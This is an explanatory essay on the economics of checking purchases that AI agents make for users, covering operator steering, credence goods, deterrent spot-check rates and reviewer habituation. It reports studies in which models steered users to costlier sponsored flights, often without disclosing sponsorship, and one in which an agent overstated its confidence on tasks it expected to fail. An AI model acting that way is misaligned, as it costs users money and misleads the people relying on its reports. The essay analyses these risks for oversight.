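# Random spot checks and the economics of monitoring purchases delegated to AI agents

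## Purchasing agents, steering, and why users cannot review every purchase

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for goods or services for a user, chooses among them and, if the user allows it, pays with the user's money. The operator is the company that runs the agent, and it may earn commissions or advertising fees from what the agent buys. Steering means choosing or recommending a purchase because it pays the operator, at the user's expense. One possible remedy is the random spot check, in which the user or an auditor reviews a small share of finished purchases to see whether they served the user. The operator never knows which purchases are reviewed.

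Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal has an agent act for it, but the agent has its own interests and knows more about the job than the principal can observe. House sellers have this problem with estate agents, and car owners have it with garages. The terms are slightly awkward for AI because the conflict of interest is between the user and the operator, who collects the commission and writes the instructions for the software called an "agent". The threat of a fine or lost business therefore works only if it reaches the operator.

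### What agents buy, and how far people let them pay

OpenAI's agents can now pay for things, but only after the user approves the purchase. The company launched ChatGPT Wallet for its Pro subscribers in the United States on 13 November 2026 and promises a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects that users will eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026). In Europe, Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had bought from independent merchants on live websites, within limits that the cardholders set.

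A user can approve a purchase without checking whether the agent chose well. For example, a user who approves a $60 blender on a payment screen sees its price but not the equally good $54 blender that the agent passed over.

Consumers are much more willing to take shopping advice from AI than to let it handle the payment. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026) reports similar results from the Visa Trust Index, in which 72 percent of US consumers have used an AI assistant for some purpose and 23 percent trust one with payments. Only one in ten consumers trust agents to complete transactions without approval, according to *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026). Visa's survey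 also found that trust rose to 61 percent when Visa secured the transaction. Visa has an obvious interest in that finding, and a secure payment protects the user's card but does not improve the agent's choice.

Unsupervised buying is still rare. AI assistants of every kind bring in less than 1 percent of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis cited by Wahba. Companies in this field also change their plans quickly. OpenAI launched its earlier Instant Checkout feature in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

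### Steering

The motive to steer varies by operator. OpenAI initially takes no cut of Wallet purchases, according to 金融界's *OpenAI联合美国运通、万事达和Visa推出ChatGPT钱包，初期仅限美国成年Pro用户* (2026), although it began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Retailers also run shopping assistants, and they earn more when those assistants sell more. Walmart has reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spend 35 percent more per order than its average customer. Steering could explain the difference, but people with large orders may also be more likely to ask for help.

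Experiments give a clearer view, because the experimenter knows what the operator asked for. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as booking assistants on a flight website. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages) named some airlines that paid the company a commission and suggested, but did not require, that the model favour them. A user then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model could choose between a flight on an airline that paid no commission and a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

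Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, models recommended it 64 percent of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation and 49 percent of the time to poorer users.

Two follow-up tests bear on who is responsible for the steering. In one, Wu and colleagues told the models what commission the company would earn (1, 10 or 20 percent) and how much money the user had. The models adjusted more readily to the user's means than to the commission, which suggests that they were mostly following the operator's suggestion rather than calculating its profit. In the other, the researchers instructed the models to serve the customer alone, the company alone, or both equally. Most models moved in the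 direction of the instruction, so an operator has considerable control over how much its agent steers. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even when told to put the customer first.

A second experiment is closer to delegated buying. The user asked the assistant to book a particular flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model at least sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88 percent of cases. When models did this, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. The researchers detected no false statements about fares, durations or stopovers, so checking the conversations only for false statements would not have revealed the steering.

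These are simulations of a single kind of purchase, with models from 2025 and earlier, and they measure what a model does when its operator nudges it, not how many operators do so. The main result has been replicated. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reran the flight experiment on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and found an average rate of 46.9 percent, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 percent. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0 percent. Asking for a table is therefore worthwhile, but it counters a suggestion in the model's instructions and would not help if the operator removed the cheaper flight from the list before the model saw it.

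### Honest error

Agents also make honest errors, which are poor purchases that no one profits from arranging. The best-documented cause is an item's position on the page.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI shopping agents in a mock online store called ACES. The store displayed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions at random and varied prices, ratings and labels, so they could separate the effect of position from the merits of the product. They estimate that if Claude Sonnet 4 picks a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the two on the right. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly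 a doubling of its price. Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped, and the bias persisted when the agent read a plain list of data with no page layout.

In the same experiments, a "sponsored" label made the ACES agents slightly less likely to choose a product, lowering a 10 percent chance of selection to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent. In the flight study, by contrast, the word came from the operator along with a suggestion, which most of the models followed. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it suggests that the steering came from the operator's instructions rather than the label.

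Crude position bias seems to be fading as models improve. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose among New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, and only five of them, all small or weak, picked the first-listed hotel almost regardless of what it offered. Other errors are still common in stronger models. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping problems, such as buying a television for a customer who has not said what it is for, and the models passed 57.2 percent of runs. About half of the failed runs ended in a purchase all the same, by 蘇's account, which works out at nearly a quarter of all runs. (Some of those purchases may have been suitable, since the test also fails a model that buys without having asked enough questions.)

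It can be hard to tell steering from an honest error by looking at the purchase. If an operator lists the hotels that pay it the most first and leaves a position-biased model to choose, that is steering, because the operator has arranged to profit. But the resulting booking looks the same as one that came about by accident. Price is also a poor guide, because models weigh price and quality differently. Kireyev found that on identical tasks, with no commission involved, the average nightly rate ranged from $247 with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Phi-4 Mini.

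Checks affect steering and honest errors differently. An operator that steers purchases gains from doing so but could lose if caught, so the prospect of a check can deter it if checks are frequent enough. That prospect does not prevent honest errors, because the operator does not gain from them. Checks can only find such errors, after which the user may get a refund and the operator may fix the cause.

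### Credence goods

Users rarely notice steering unaided, for an economic reason that Michael Darby and Edi Karni set out in 1973 in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Economists already distinguished qualities that a buyer can judge before paying, such as the colour of a coat, from qualities that show only in use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after normal use without paying for further information. In their example, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, and so never finds out whether the operation was necessary. Goods and services in which such qualities matter are now called credence goods.

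A household can judge most of what it buys by using it. It knows within a week, for example, whether a kettle boils. But when an agent chooses the kettle, that choice is a service too, and it is a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard to judge even after the purchase. Users have no reason to suspect that the agent skipped an equivalent kettle for $6 less if theirs works, or that a comparable flight to Mumbai cost half as much if they landed on time. To find out, they would have to repeat much of the search they delegated, and by then the prices may have changed.

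Darby and Karni also considered trades such as car repair, where the firm that diagnoses the fault sells the remedy. A purchasing agent whose operator earns commissions is in much the same position, but it may make hundreds of purchases a year for the same customer, each too small to be worth disputing.

### A household and a flight

The round figures below, for an imaginary household, illustrate how small these amounts are and how much they add up to.

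| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Purchases delegated per year | 200 |
| Average price | $60 |
| Time per purchase without the agent | 12 minutes |
| Time per purchase with the agent | 2 minutes |
| Time to check one purchase | 8 minutes |
| Value of the household's time | $24 an hour |
| Extra cost to the household of a steered purchase | $6 |
| Gain from steering (*g*): what the operator earns on a steered purchase | $3 |
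| Detection rate (*d*): chance that a check of a steered purchase exposes the steering | 0.5 |
| Sanction (*F*): future profit the operator loses if the household leaves | $60 |

Delegation saves this household 10 minutes a purchase, or a little over 33 hours a year, worth $800 at 40 cents a minute. If the operator steered every purchase, the household would overpay by $1,200 and would be better off shopping for itself. The operator would earn an extra $600.

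The household could review all 200 purchases, but at 8 minutes each the checks would take almost 27 hours, four fifths of the time the agent had saved, and would still miss half of any steering. Users cannot review every purchase in the sense that doing so would leave little point in having the agent. The share of purchases that the household does check is its checking rate (*p*). The table leaves it out because the household chooses it.

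The operator gains only $3 each time it steers a purchase, but it loses $60, what it earns from 20 steered purchases, if the household catches it once and leaves.

If the agent also makes one large purchase, a $900 flight, steering it costs the user $90 and earns the operator $20. The overcharge is still a tenth of the price, but the user loses 15 times as much as on an everyday purchase, while the operator gains almost seven times as much.

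## How much checking uses up the time that delegation saves

### The break-even checking rate

Every check takes back some of the time that delegation saved. The break-even checking rate is the checking rate at which nothing is left:

break-even checking rate = minutes saved per purchase ÷ minutes per check

In the household example, delegation saves 10 minutes a purchase and a check takes 8, so the formula gives 125 percent. A rate above 100 percent means the household can check every purchase and still save time, though here only 2 minutes a purchase.

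More thorough checks would eliminate that margin. Eight minutes might be enough to compare the purchase with a few alternatives, but repeating the whole search would take the household the original 12 minutes of shopping, plus perhaps 3 to compare the results. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking 67 percent of purchases would use up all the time saved. Checking one purchase in ten would use up an average of 1.5 of the 10 minutes saved per purchase, so delegation would still save time.

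### When a check pays for itself

Delegating a purchase saves the household 10 minutes, worth $4, but a steered purchase costs it an extra $6. If the household never checks, it gains from delegation only if the operator steers fewer than two thirds of its purchases.

A check takes $3.20 worth of the household's time, but it can also recover money. Suppose the operator refunds the full overcharge whenever a check exposes steering. Checks expose only half of the steering they examine, so a check recovers an average of $3 from a steered purchase and nothing from any other. Checking an everyday purchase therefore loses money even if the household is certain that the operator steered it. If the operator steers one purchase in four, the expected recovery is 75 cents per check, which is worth less than two minutes of the household's time.

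The table shows the yearly value of delegation to the household, after subtracting the cost of checks and any overcharges the household fails to recover.

| Checking rate | No steering | A quarter of purchases steered | Half steered | All steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $800 | $500 | $200 | −$400 |
| 10% | $736 | $451 | $166 | −$404 |
| 100% | $160 | $10 | −$140 | −$440 |

More checking makes the household worse off in every column. If the household checks everything, delegation becomes a loss once the operator steers about 27 percent of purchases, compared with 67 percent if it checks nothing. But each column holds the amount of steering fixed, so the comparison leaves out the main reason to check small purchases, which is that checks may deter steering.

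Checks also find honest errors, but this adds little to their value. At the same detection rate, an error would have to cost more than $6.40 for an 8-minute check to be worth the time, even if the household knew the error was there. Some errors cost much more, such as buying a part that does not fit, but the household would notice those without a check.

For the $900 flight, by contrast, steering costs the user $90, of which a check recovers $45 on average. A $3.20 check is therefore worthwhile once the chance of steering exceeds about 7 percent ($3.20 ÷ $45). If the check took half an hour, the threshold would be 27 percent.

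A 7 percent chance of steering is plausible, since most models in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment usually followed instructions that favoured sponsors. If one operator in five gave such instructions and its agent followed them half the time, the chance would be 10 percent. At that rate, with overcharges of a tenth of the price, an 8-minute check pays for itself on purchases above $640.

### How long a check should take

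The household can spend more or less than 8 minutes on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how long a person should spend checking work done by AI. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once and lost more time bandaging his throat than he had saved.

In Lijo's model, a worker receives a draft that contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error. Each further minute of checking adds less to that chance. A detected error takes *R* minutes to repair, while a missed one takes up more time later, *c* minutes. The worker chooses *V* to minimise the expected total time spent on checking, repairs and missed errors.

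Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if it saves more than a minute on average. The first minute is the most valuable, and it saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* minutes. Checking is therefore not worth starting unless the error rate exceeds a threshold:

*q*\* = *κ* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

Lijo gives an example in which errors take 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed. The threshold error rate, *q*\*, is then 0.85 percent. Above it, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*\*), where *q* is the error rate. A tenfold rise in the error rate therefore adds about 11.5 minutes of checking, whether from 1 to 10 percent or from 10 to 100.

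The same formulas apply to the flight. If an 8-minute check exposes half of all steering, *κ* is about 11.5 minutes. The $90 overcharge is worth 225 minutes of the household's time, so the threshold is about 5 percent, ignoring the time it takes to claim a refund. The household should check for 18 minutes if the chance of steering is 25 percent, and for 26 minutes if it is 50 percent. For an everyday purchase, the threshold is 77 percent. Above that rate, a very short check would save more time than it takes, but the household should have stopped delegating at a lower rate.

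A worker who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the threshold rate, however good or bad the AI is. For the flight, about 5 percent of bookings would involve undetected steering whether the operator steered a quarter of them or half. A better AI makes the work faster because the worker checks less, but just as many errors get through until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Easier checking reduces the number of missed errors, and a purchasing agent could make checking easier by listing every option it considered, with prices.

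The exact results depend on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo found that the logarithmic rule fails with other curves. The assumed curve may not fit steering. For example, a household will not find a cheaper flight that the operator removed from the agent's shortlist, however long it studies the list.

### The cost of too much trust

Lijo also calculates how much time a worker loses by trusting an AI too much. A worker who believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it really is checks for less time and loses *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes overall, provided they still do some checking. In Lijo's example, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten appears to save about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating it by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes, so it is safer to err on the side of suspicion.

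If the household thinks the chance of steering on the flight is 5 percent when it is really 25 percent, it does not check and loses an average of $22.50 to overcharges. An 18-minute check would bring the average cost down to about $12, including the household's time.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using document review rather than shopping. The reviewer checked short briefs that each gave nine financial figures for three companies. In some briefs, Lijo had deliberately changed one figure. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

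When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, but in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2 percent it looked up none in three quarters of reviews, and at 10 percent or more it always looked up every figure.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30 percent but told it that the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When it was given the true rate, it missed no errors. Under the time values in its instructions, relying on the false rate saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3 percent rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

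The reviewer also wasted effort in a separate test with no planted errors. It had no information about the drafting model's record, so it checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected none. The experiment used only one reviewing model and stated the costs, which a household has to guess. Still, it shows how much a reviewer's expectations about the work can affect the effort spent checking it.

An operator has a reason to encourage trust in its agent. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The user should delegate only if the chance of success exceeds 1 − (saving ÷ value at stake). For an everyday purchase with a saving of $4 and $6 at stake, the chance must exceed one third, which matches the two-thirds limit on steering.

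Researchers gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that this eliminated 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew that the agent exaggerated, because the user could no longer tell easy tasks from hard ones by reading its reports. An agent's own assurance that it chose well is therefore a poor substitute for a check.

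### Shopping by hand, checking the agent or trusting it

The household can also stop delegating. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how often to delegate and how carefully to verify the result. Depending on the circumstances, the worker's best policy is to do the task by hand, delegate and verify, or delegate without verifying, and a small change can move the worker abruptly from one policy to another.

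Suppose, for example, that finding the flight by hand would take an hour, worth $24, and that delegating the search takes 2 minutes. The table gives the average cost of each policy, counting time and unrecovered overcharges.

| Policy | 5% chance of steering | 25% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate without checking | $5.30 | $23.30 | $54.80 |
| Delegate and check for 8 minutes | $6.25 | $15.25 | $31.00 |
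| Search by hand | $24.00 | $24.00 | $24.00 |

Delegating without a check is best when the chance of steering is no more than about 7 percent, and delegating with a check is best from there to 44 percent. Above that, the household should search by hand. But if searching by hand took only 12 minutes, as for an everyday purchase, the household should do so once the chance of steering passed 4.4 percent, and checking would never be the best policy.

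The jumps occur because, for a given amount of checking, the payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating every similar task is too. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker can move gradually from unverified to verified delegation by starting with a very light check. The household's move is abrupt because its check has a fixed length.

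If checks did not affect how much the operator steered purchases, the household should check either all purchases of a given kind or none. Checking one flight in ten would make little sense as a way to recover money. The reasons for random spot checks are therefore to deter steering and to learn about the operator.

Huang and colleagues also show that a better AI can make results worse. People who are bad at spotting its mistakes may stop doing the task themselves and delegate it without checking the AI's work, even though they would have done it better than the AI. Overconfidence in the AI makes this more likely.

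One illustration of the model uses data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' diagnoses completely in 44.7 percent of cases, compared with 36.8 percent for the AI. With the AI's help, the clinician worked about a third faster but matched the experts completely in only 39.5 percent. According to the model, the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The data cover one person and few cases, and were chosen to show how to fit the model rather than to test it. Still, they show why a household should not assume that its detection rate is as high as 50 percent.

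### Whether verification is becoming the scarce resource

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking will limit what people gain from AI agents in general. Computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to do, but verification depends on human time and experience. They model the cost of verification as the verifier's wage times the time it takes for the true outcome to emerge, divided by the verifier's experience. As agents do more, people can afford to verify a shrinking share of the work, so they will have to check only a sample. Jane Wu, one of the three, calls unchecked work a hidden debt in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026).

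The household's figures partly support this. Even an agent that needed no attention would raise the saving from 10 minutes a purchase to only 12, and each check would still take 8 minutes. If the household checked every purchase, it could shop at most one and a half times as fast as it does by hand.

The same limit applies to office work. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If they review everything, GPT-5 can make them at most 3.6 times faster, however good its work is. In one study cited by *Waypoint* (2026), programmers spent 22.4 percent of session time on verification.

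Anyone can compare two kettles, whereas the work that Catalini and colleagues mainly have in mind needs experienced verifiers, who are scarce and expensive. Checking an everyday purchase still costs too much because the sums at stake are small, and nobody should spend $3.20 worth of time to recover at most $3. In their scheme, such a purchase falls into the "Runaway Risk Zone", which covers tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

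Checking may also become faster. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that if checking is difficult only because nobody has invested in tools for it, the problem should ease as the tools improve. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) separates routine work that a computer can check, which needs almost no human effort even as volume grows, from routine work that a person must review, which needs effort in proportion to volume. Shopping could move from the second group towards the first if software compared each purchase with the alternatives available at the time. In the household example, a tool that cut a check from 8 minutes to 1 would lower its cost to 40 cents. At the same detection rate, checking everyday purchases would then pay for itself if the operator steered more than 13 percent of them.

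Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to verify AI, because a checker that shares the agent's blind spots gives false confidence. This objection is serious for honest errors but weaker for steering, which comes largely from the operator's instructions and commissions. A checking agent from an independent company would not have those instructions, although it might earn commissions of its own.

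The paper also predicts that companies will verify too little, since each company pays for its own checks while others share the benefits. Customers of the same operator have a similar problem, because a household that catches steering may protect thousands of others but has to do the whole check itself. However, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which uses a different economic model, finds that owners of AI systems do not necessarily buy too little verification, and that a small coordinated cut in verification could even raise welfare when there is no common risk. Both papers are theoretical, so neither shows how much verification companies actually buy.

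### Why people check less over time

The calculations so far assume that checks stay equally thorough over time. But people may put less effort into reviewing an agent's work once they are used to it.

The most direct evidence comes from software. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. The average number of detailed comments fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of reviews and the last. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient toward all code.

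Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because justified trust would lead reviewers to approve more without inspecting less. But in Lijo's model, a well-informed reviewer does inspect less when the error rate falls. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly, so the reviewers may have been right to inspect less.

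Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, give it more freedom as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rises above 40 percent by the time they have used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have stopped routinely approving steps and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That can work for software, where a failure is often visible, but a steered purchase usually looks fine, so nothing prompts the user to intervene.

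Researchers can separate careless reviewing from a sensible response to better work only if they hold the quality of the work constant. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 813 managers the same documents with built-in errors and told them the author was an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. On average, the label made no significant difference.

Among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, however, the "AI employee" label reduced review accuracy by 16 percent compared with the "AI tool" label. These managers also held themselves less responsible for the documents and were more likely to ask for another review. This subgroup result comes from a preliminary draft and concerns a label rather than trust built up over time. But the documents were identical, so the drop in accuracy cannot be a response to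 better work.

Experienced reviewers also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that some developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. A shopper might similarly accept a high star rating or the agent's own explanation as proof of a good choice. *Waypoint* cites studies showing that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, while sources can help them judge when to rely on it. A list of current prices from other sellers is therefore more useful for checking a purchase than the agent's justification of its choice.

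A household may become less careful without seeing any change in its checking rate. It could still review one purchase in ten but spend 4 minutes on each instead of 8. With Lijo's detection curve, that would halve the time spent on checks and lower the detection rate from 50 to 29 percent.

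## How often to check so that steering does not pay

Whether checks deter the operator from steering depends on how often the household checks, how much the checks detect and what the operator stands to lose.

### The deterrence condition

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offender as someone who weighs costs and benefits like anybody else. The offender gains *Y* from an offence and suffers a punishment worth *f* with probability *π*. The expected utility of the offence is

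*π* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *π*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* is the value the offender puts on a sum of money. An offender who cares only about the average outcome values each dollar equally, and the expression shortens to *Y* − *πf*. The offence pays if the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times its size.

An operator loses money only if the household checks a steered purchase and the check exposes the steering, so *π* is the checking rate times the detection rate. With *g* as the gain and *F* as the sanction, a steered purchase earns the operator an average of *g* − *p* × *d* × *F*. Steering stops paying when

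*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*

The lowest rate that satisfies this is the deterrent checking rate:

deterrent checking rate = *g* ÷ (*d* × *F*)

For the household, this is $3 ÷ (0.5 × $60), or 10 percent. At that rate, an operator that steers every purchase makes 20 purchases on average before a check exposes it. It earns an extra $60 and then loses $60. If the household checked only 5 percent of purchases, the operator would make 40 on average and earn an extra $120 before losing the same $60.

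The condition assumes that the operator knows the checking rate and keeps its gain even when caught. It also assumes that the operator is risk-neutral, so it treats a certain loss of $3 the same as a one-in-twenty chance of losing $60, and that the household picks purchases to check at random and always carries out the sanction.

If the operator must also return its gain, exposure costs it *F* + *g*, and the household's deterrent rate falls from 10 to 9.5 percent. But if returning the gain were the only sanction, the operator would break even when caught and keep $3 otherwise, so steering would pay unless every steered purchase were detected.

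Tax evasion is a similar case. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, report that the United States audited 1.7 percent of individual tax returns in 1995. Taxpayers caught wrongly underpaying owed the missing tax plus a penalty of about 20 percent, so each dollar of underpayment cost an average of 2 cents. At that penalty, the authorities would have had to catch 83 percent of underpayments to deter a risk-neutral taxpayer.

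### The household's deterrent checking rate

The table applies the formula to the household's 200 everyday purchases, on which delegation saves 2,000 minutes a year.

| Case | Detection rate | Sanction | Deterrent checking rate | Checks a year | Minutes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50% | $60 | 10% | 20 | 160 |
| Household leaves after only half of exposures | 50% | $30 (average) | 20% | 40 | 320 |
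| Weaker checks | 18% | $60 | 28% | 56 | 448 |
| Refund only | 50% | $6 | 100% | 200 | 1,600 |
| Very weak checks | 3% | $60 | None | – | – |

On the original figures, the checks cost the household $64 worth of time a year, leaving it $736 of the $800 that delegation saves. The checks save more than they cost if the operator would otherwise steer at least 11 purchases a year, each at a loss of $6 to the household.

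With a detection rate of 3 percent, even checking every purchase would not be enough. The operator would gain $3 on each steered purchase and lose an average of only $1.80 from the $60 sanction. For the average loss to match the gain, the detection rate has to be at least 5 percent.

Checking more often than deterrence requires is wasteful. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a similar problem, in which a lender or admissions office audits applicants who may fake their qualifications. If deterrence is worthwhile, decisions in their model are most accurate at the lowest audit rate that deters faking. Above that rate, extra audits only produce more false accusations, because no fakers are left to deter. For the household, checking 20 percent of purchases instead of 10 would cost another $64 a year without deterring any more steering.

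However, the household can only guess the figures in the formula, and checking too little is much worse than checking too much. If it checks 9 percent of purchases, steering pays on every purchase, while checking 11 percent costs only $6.40 a year more than checking 10 percent. Checking 15 percent would cost $96 a year and would still deter the operator if its gain were $4.50 instead of $3, or if checks exposed a third of steering instead of half.

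The detection rate may also depend on how the operator steers. Suppose checks expose half the cases in which the agent recommends a sponsored product over a cheaper one on its list, but only a tenth of those in which the operator removed the cheaper product beforehand. The operator would switch to removing products, and the rate of checking needed to deter steering would rise from 10 to 50 percent. The household should therefore base its calculation on the method that is hardest to detect, provided it is as profitable as the others.

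### What a user can do to the operator

A refund is the easiest sanction to ask for and one of the weakest. It costs the operator $6 when a check exposes an everyday steer, which is enough to deter steering only if the household checks every purchase. If the seller pays the refund, the operator may lose nothing. Refunds work better when the overcharge is large compared with the operator's gain. On the $900 flight, steering costs the user $90 and earns the operator $20, so a refund alone would deter it at a checking rate of 44 percent.

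A chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses the payment, is usually meant for fraud, missing goods or goods that differ from their description. A working blender that cost $6 too much is unlikely to qualify, especially if the user approved the payment. The refund also comes from the seller. The operator might have to return its commission, but that alone does not deter it from steering.

If the household leaves, the operator loses much more: the $60 of future profit in the example. But the threat to leave is less convincing because the household would lose something too. If there is no other agent to move to, it has to go back to shopping by hand. Delegation is still worth $500 a year to the household when the operator steers a quarter of its purchases, so a well-informed operator would expect it to complain but stay.

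If a rival exists, the household has to weigh the cost of switching. Suppose moving its cards, addresses and preferences to another agent takes two hours, worth $48. The household recovers that $48 within a year if the rival steers at least eight fewer purchases. If every operator steers about as much, the household has no reason to move. Operators would also lose less when customers leave, since each would gain customers from the others. Prepaying for a year further weakens the threat of leaving, because the operator already has the money. With a detection rate of 50 percent, no checking rate deters steering once the operator's expected loss from an exposure falls below $6.

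A public complaint can make up for this. If the household's review persuades one other household to leave, the sanction doubles to $120 and the deterrent rate falls to 5 percent, or 10 checks a year. Regulators can add fines, which do not depend on any customer's willingness to leave.

### Rare checks with severe sanctions

Under the formula, a tenfold increase in the sanction allows a tenfold cut in checking, which saves the household time. If exposure cost the operator $600, the household would need only two checks a year, and at $6,000 it would need only one every five years. Becker made this argument for law enforcement. Catching offenders costs money but raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are risk-neutral, society does best with a very large fine and a probability of punishment close to zero.

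One obstacle is that offenders cannot pay unlimited fines. Polinsky and Shavell therefore restate the result as a fine equal to everything a risk-neutral offender owns, combined with just enough enforcement. A large operator could easily pay $6,000, but the household cannot make it pay.

Employers have a similar problem with their staff. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, found that firms spent heavily on supervision and looked at every expense claim, at least briefly, instead of spot-checking a few and punishing abuses severely. In theory, firms could check workers very rarely if they asked them to post a large bond and kept the bond of anyone they caught cheating.

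One of their examples closely resembles steering. Employees who book business trips can choose airlines that give them frequent-flyer miles, even when another flight would be better for the firm. Experts estimated that firms could save up to $3 billion a year by recovering these rewards. Most large firms had given up trying to collect them, and none had announced spot checks with severe penalties.

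Dickens and colleagues think the most likely reasons for this restraint are that the law limits penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. The legal limits are a problem for the household too, because a court might well refuse to enforce a $6,000 penalty for a $6 overcharge, even if an operator had agreed to it.

A deposit could make a larger sanction possible. *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2019) studies sales in which a buyer and seller lodge deposits with a program that pays out automatically under agreed conditions. The deposits have to cover every payment that might fall due, and tying up the money has a cost. A $600 deposit for each household would cost the operator $30 a year at 5 percent interest. The household could then make 2 checks instead of 20, saving about $58 worth of time.

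A household that can claim $600 has a strong incentive to make false accusations. Sending the money to charity would not solve this because, as Dickens and colleagues point out about workers' bonds, whoever decides whether the bond is forfeited can still use the threat to extract favours.

### False alarms

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish operators that do not steer. Polinsky and Shavell show that what deters is the difference between the expected punishment for offending and the expected punishment for obeying the law. If *a* is the chance that a check of an honest purchase wrongly reports steering, the condition becomes

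*p* × (*d* − *a*) × *F* ≥ *g*

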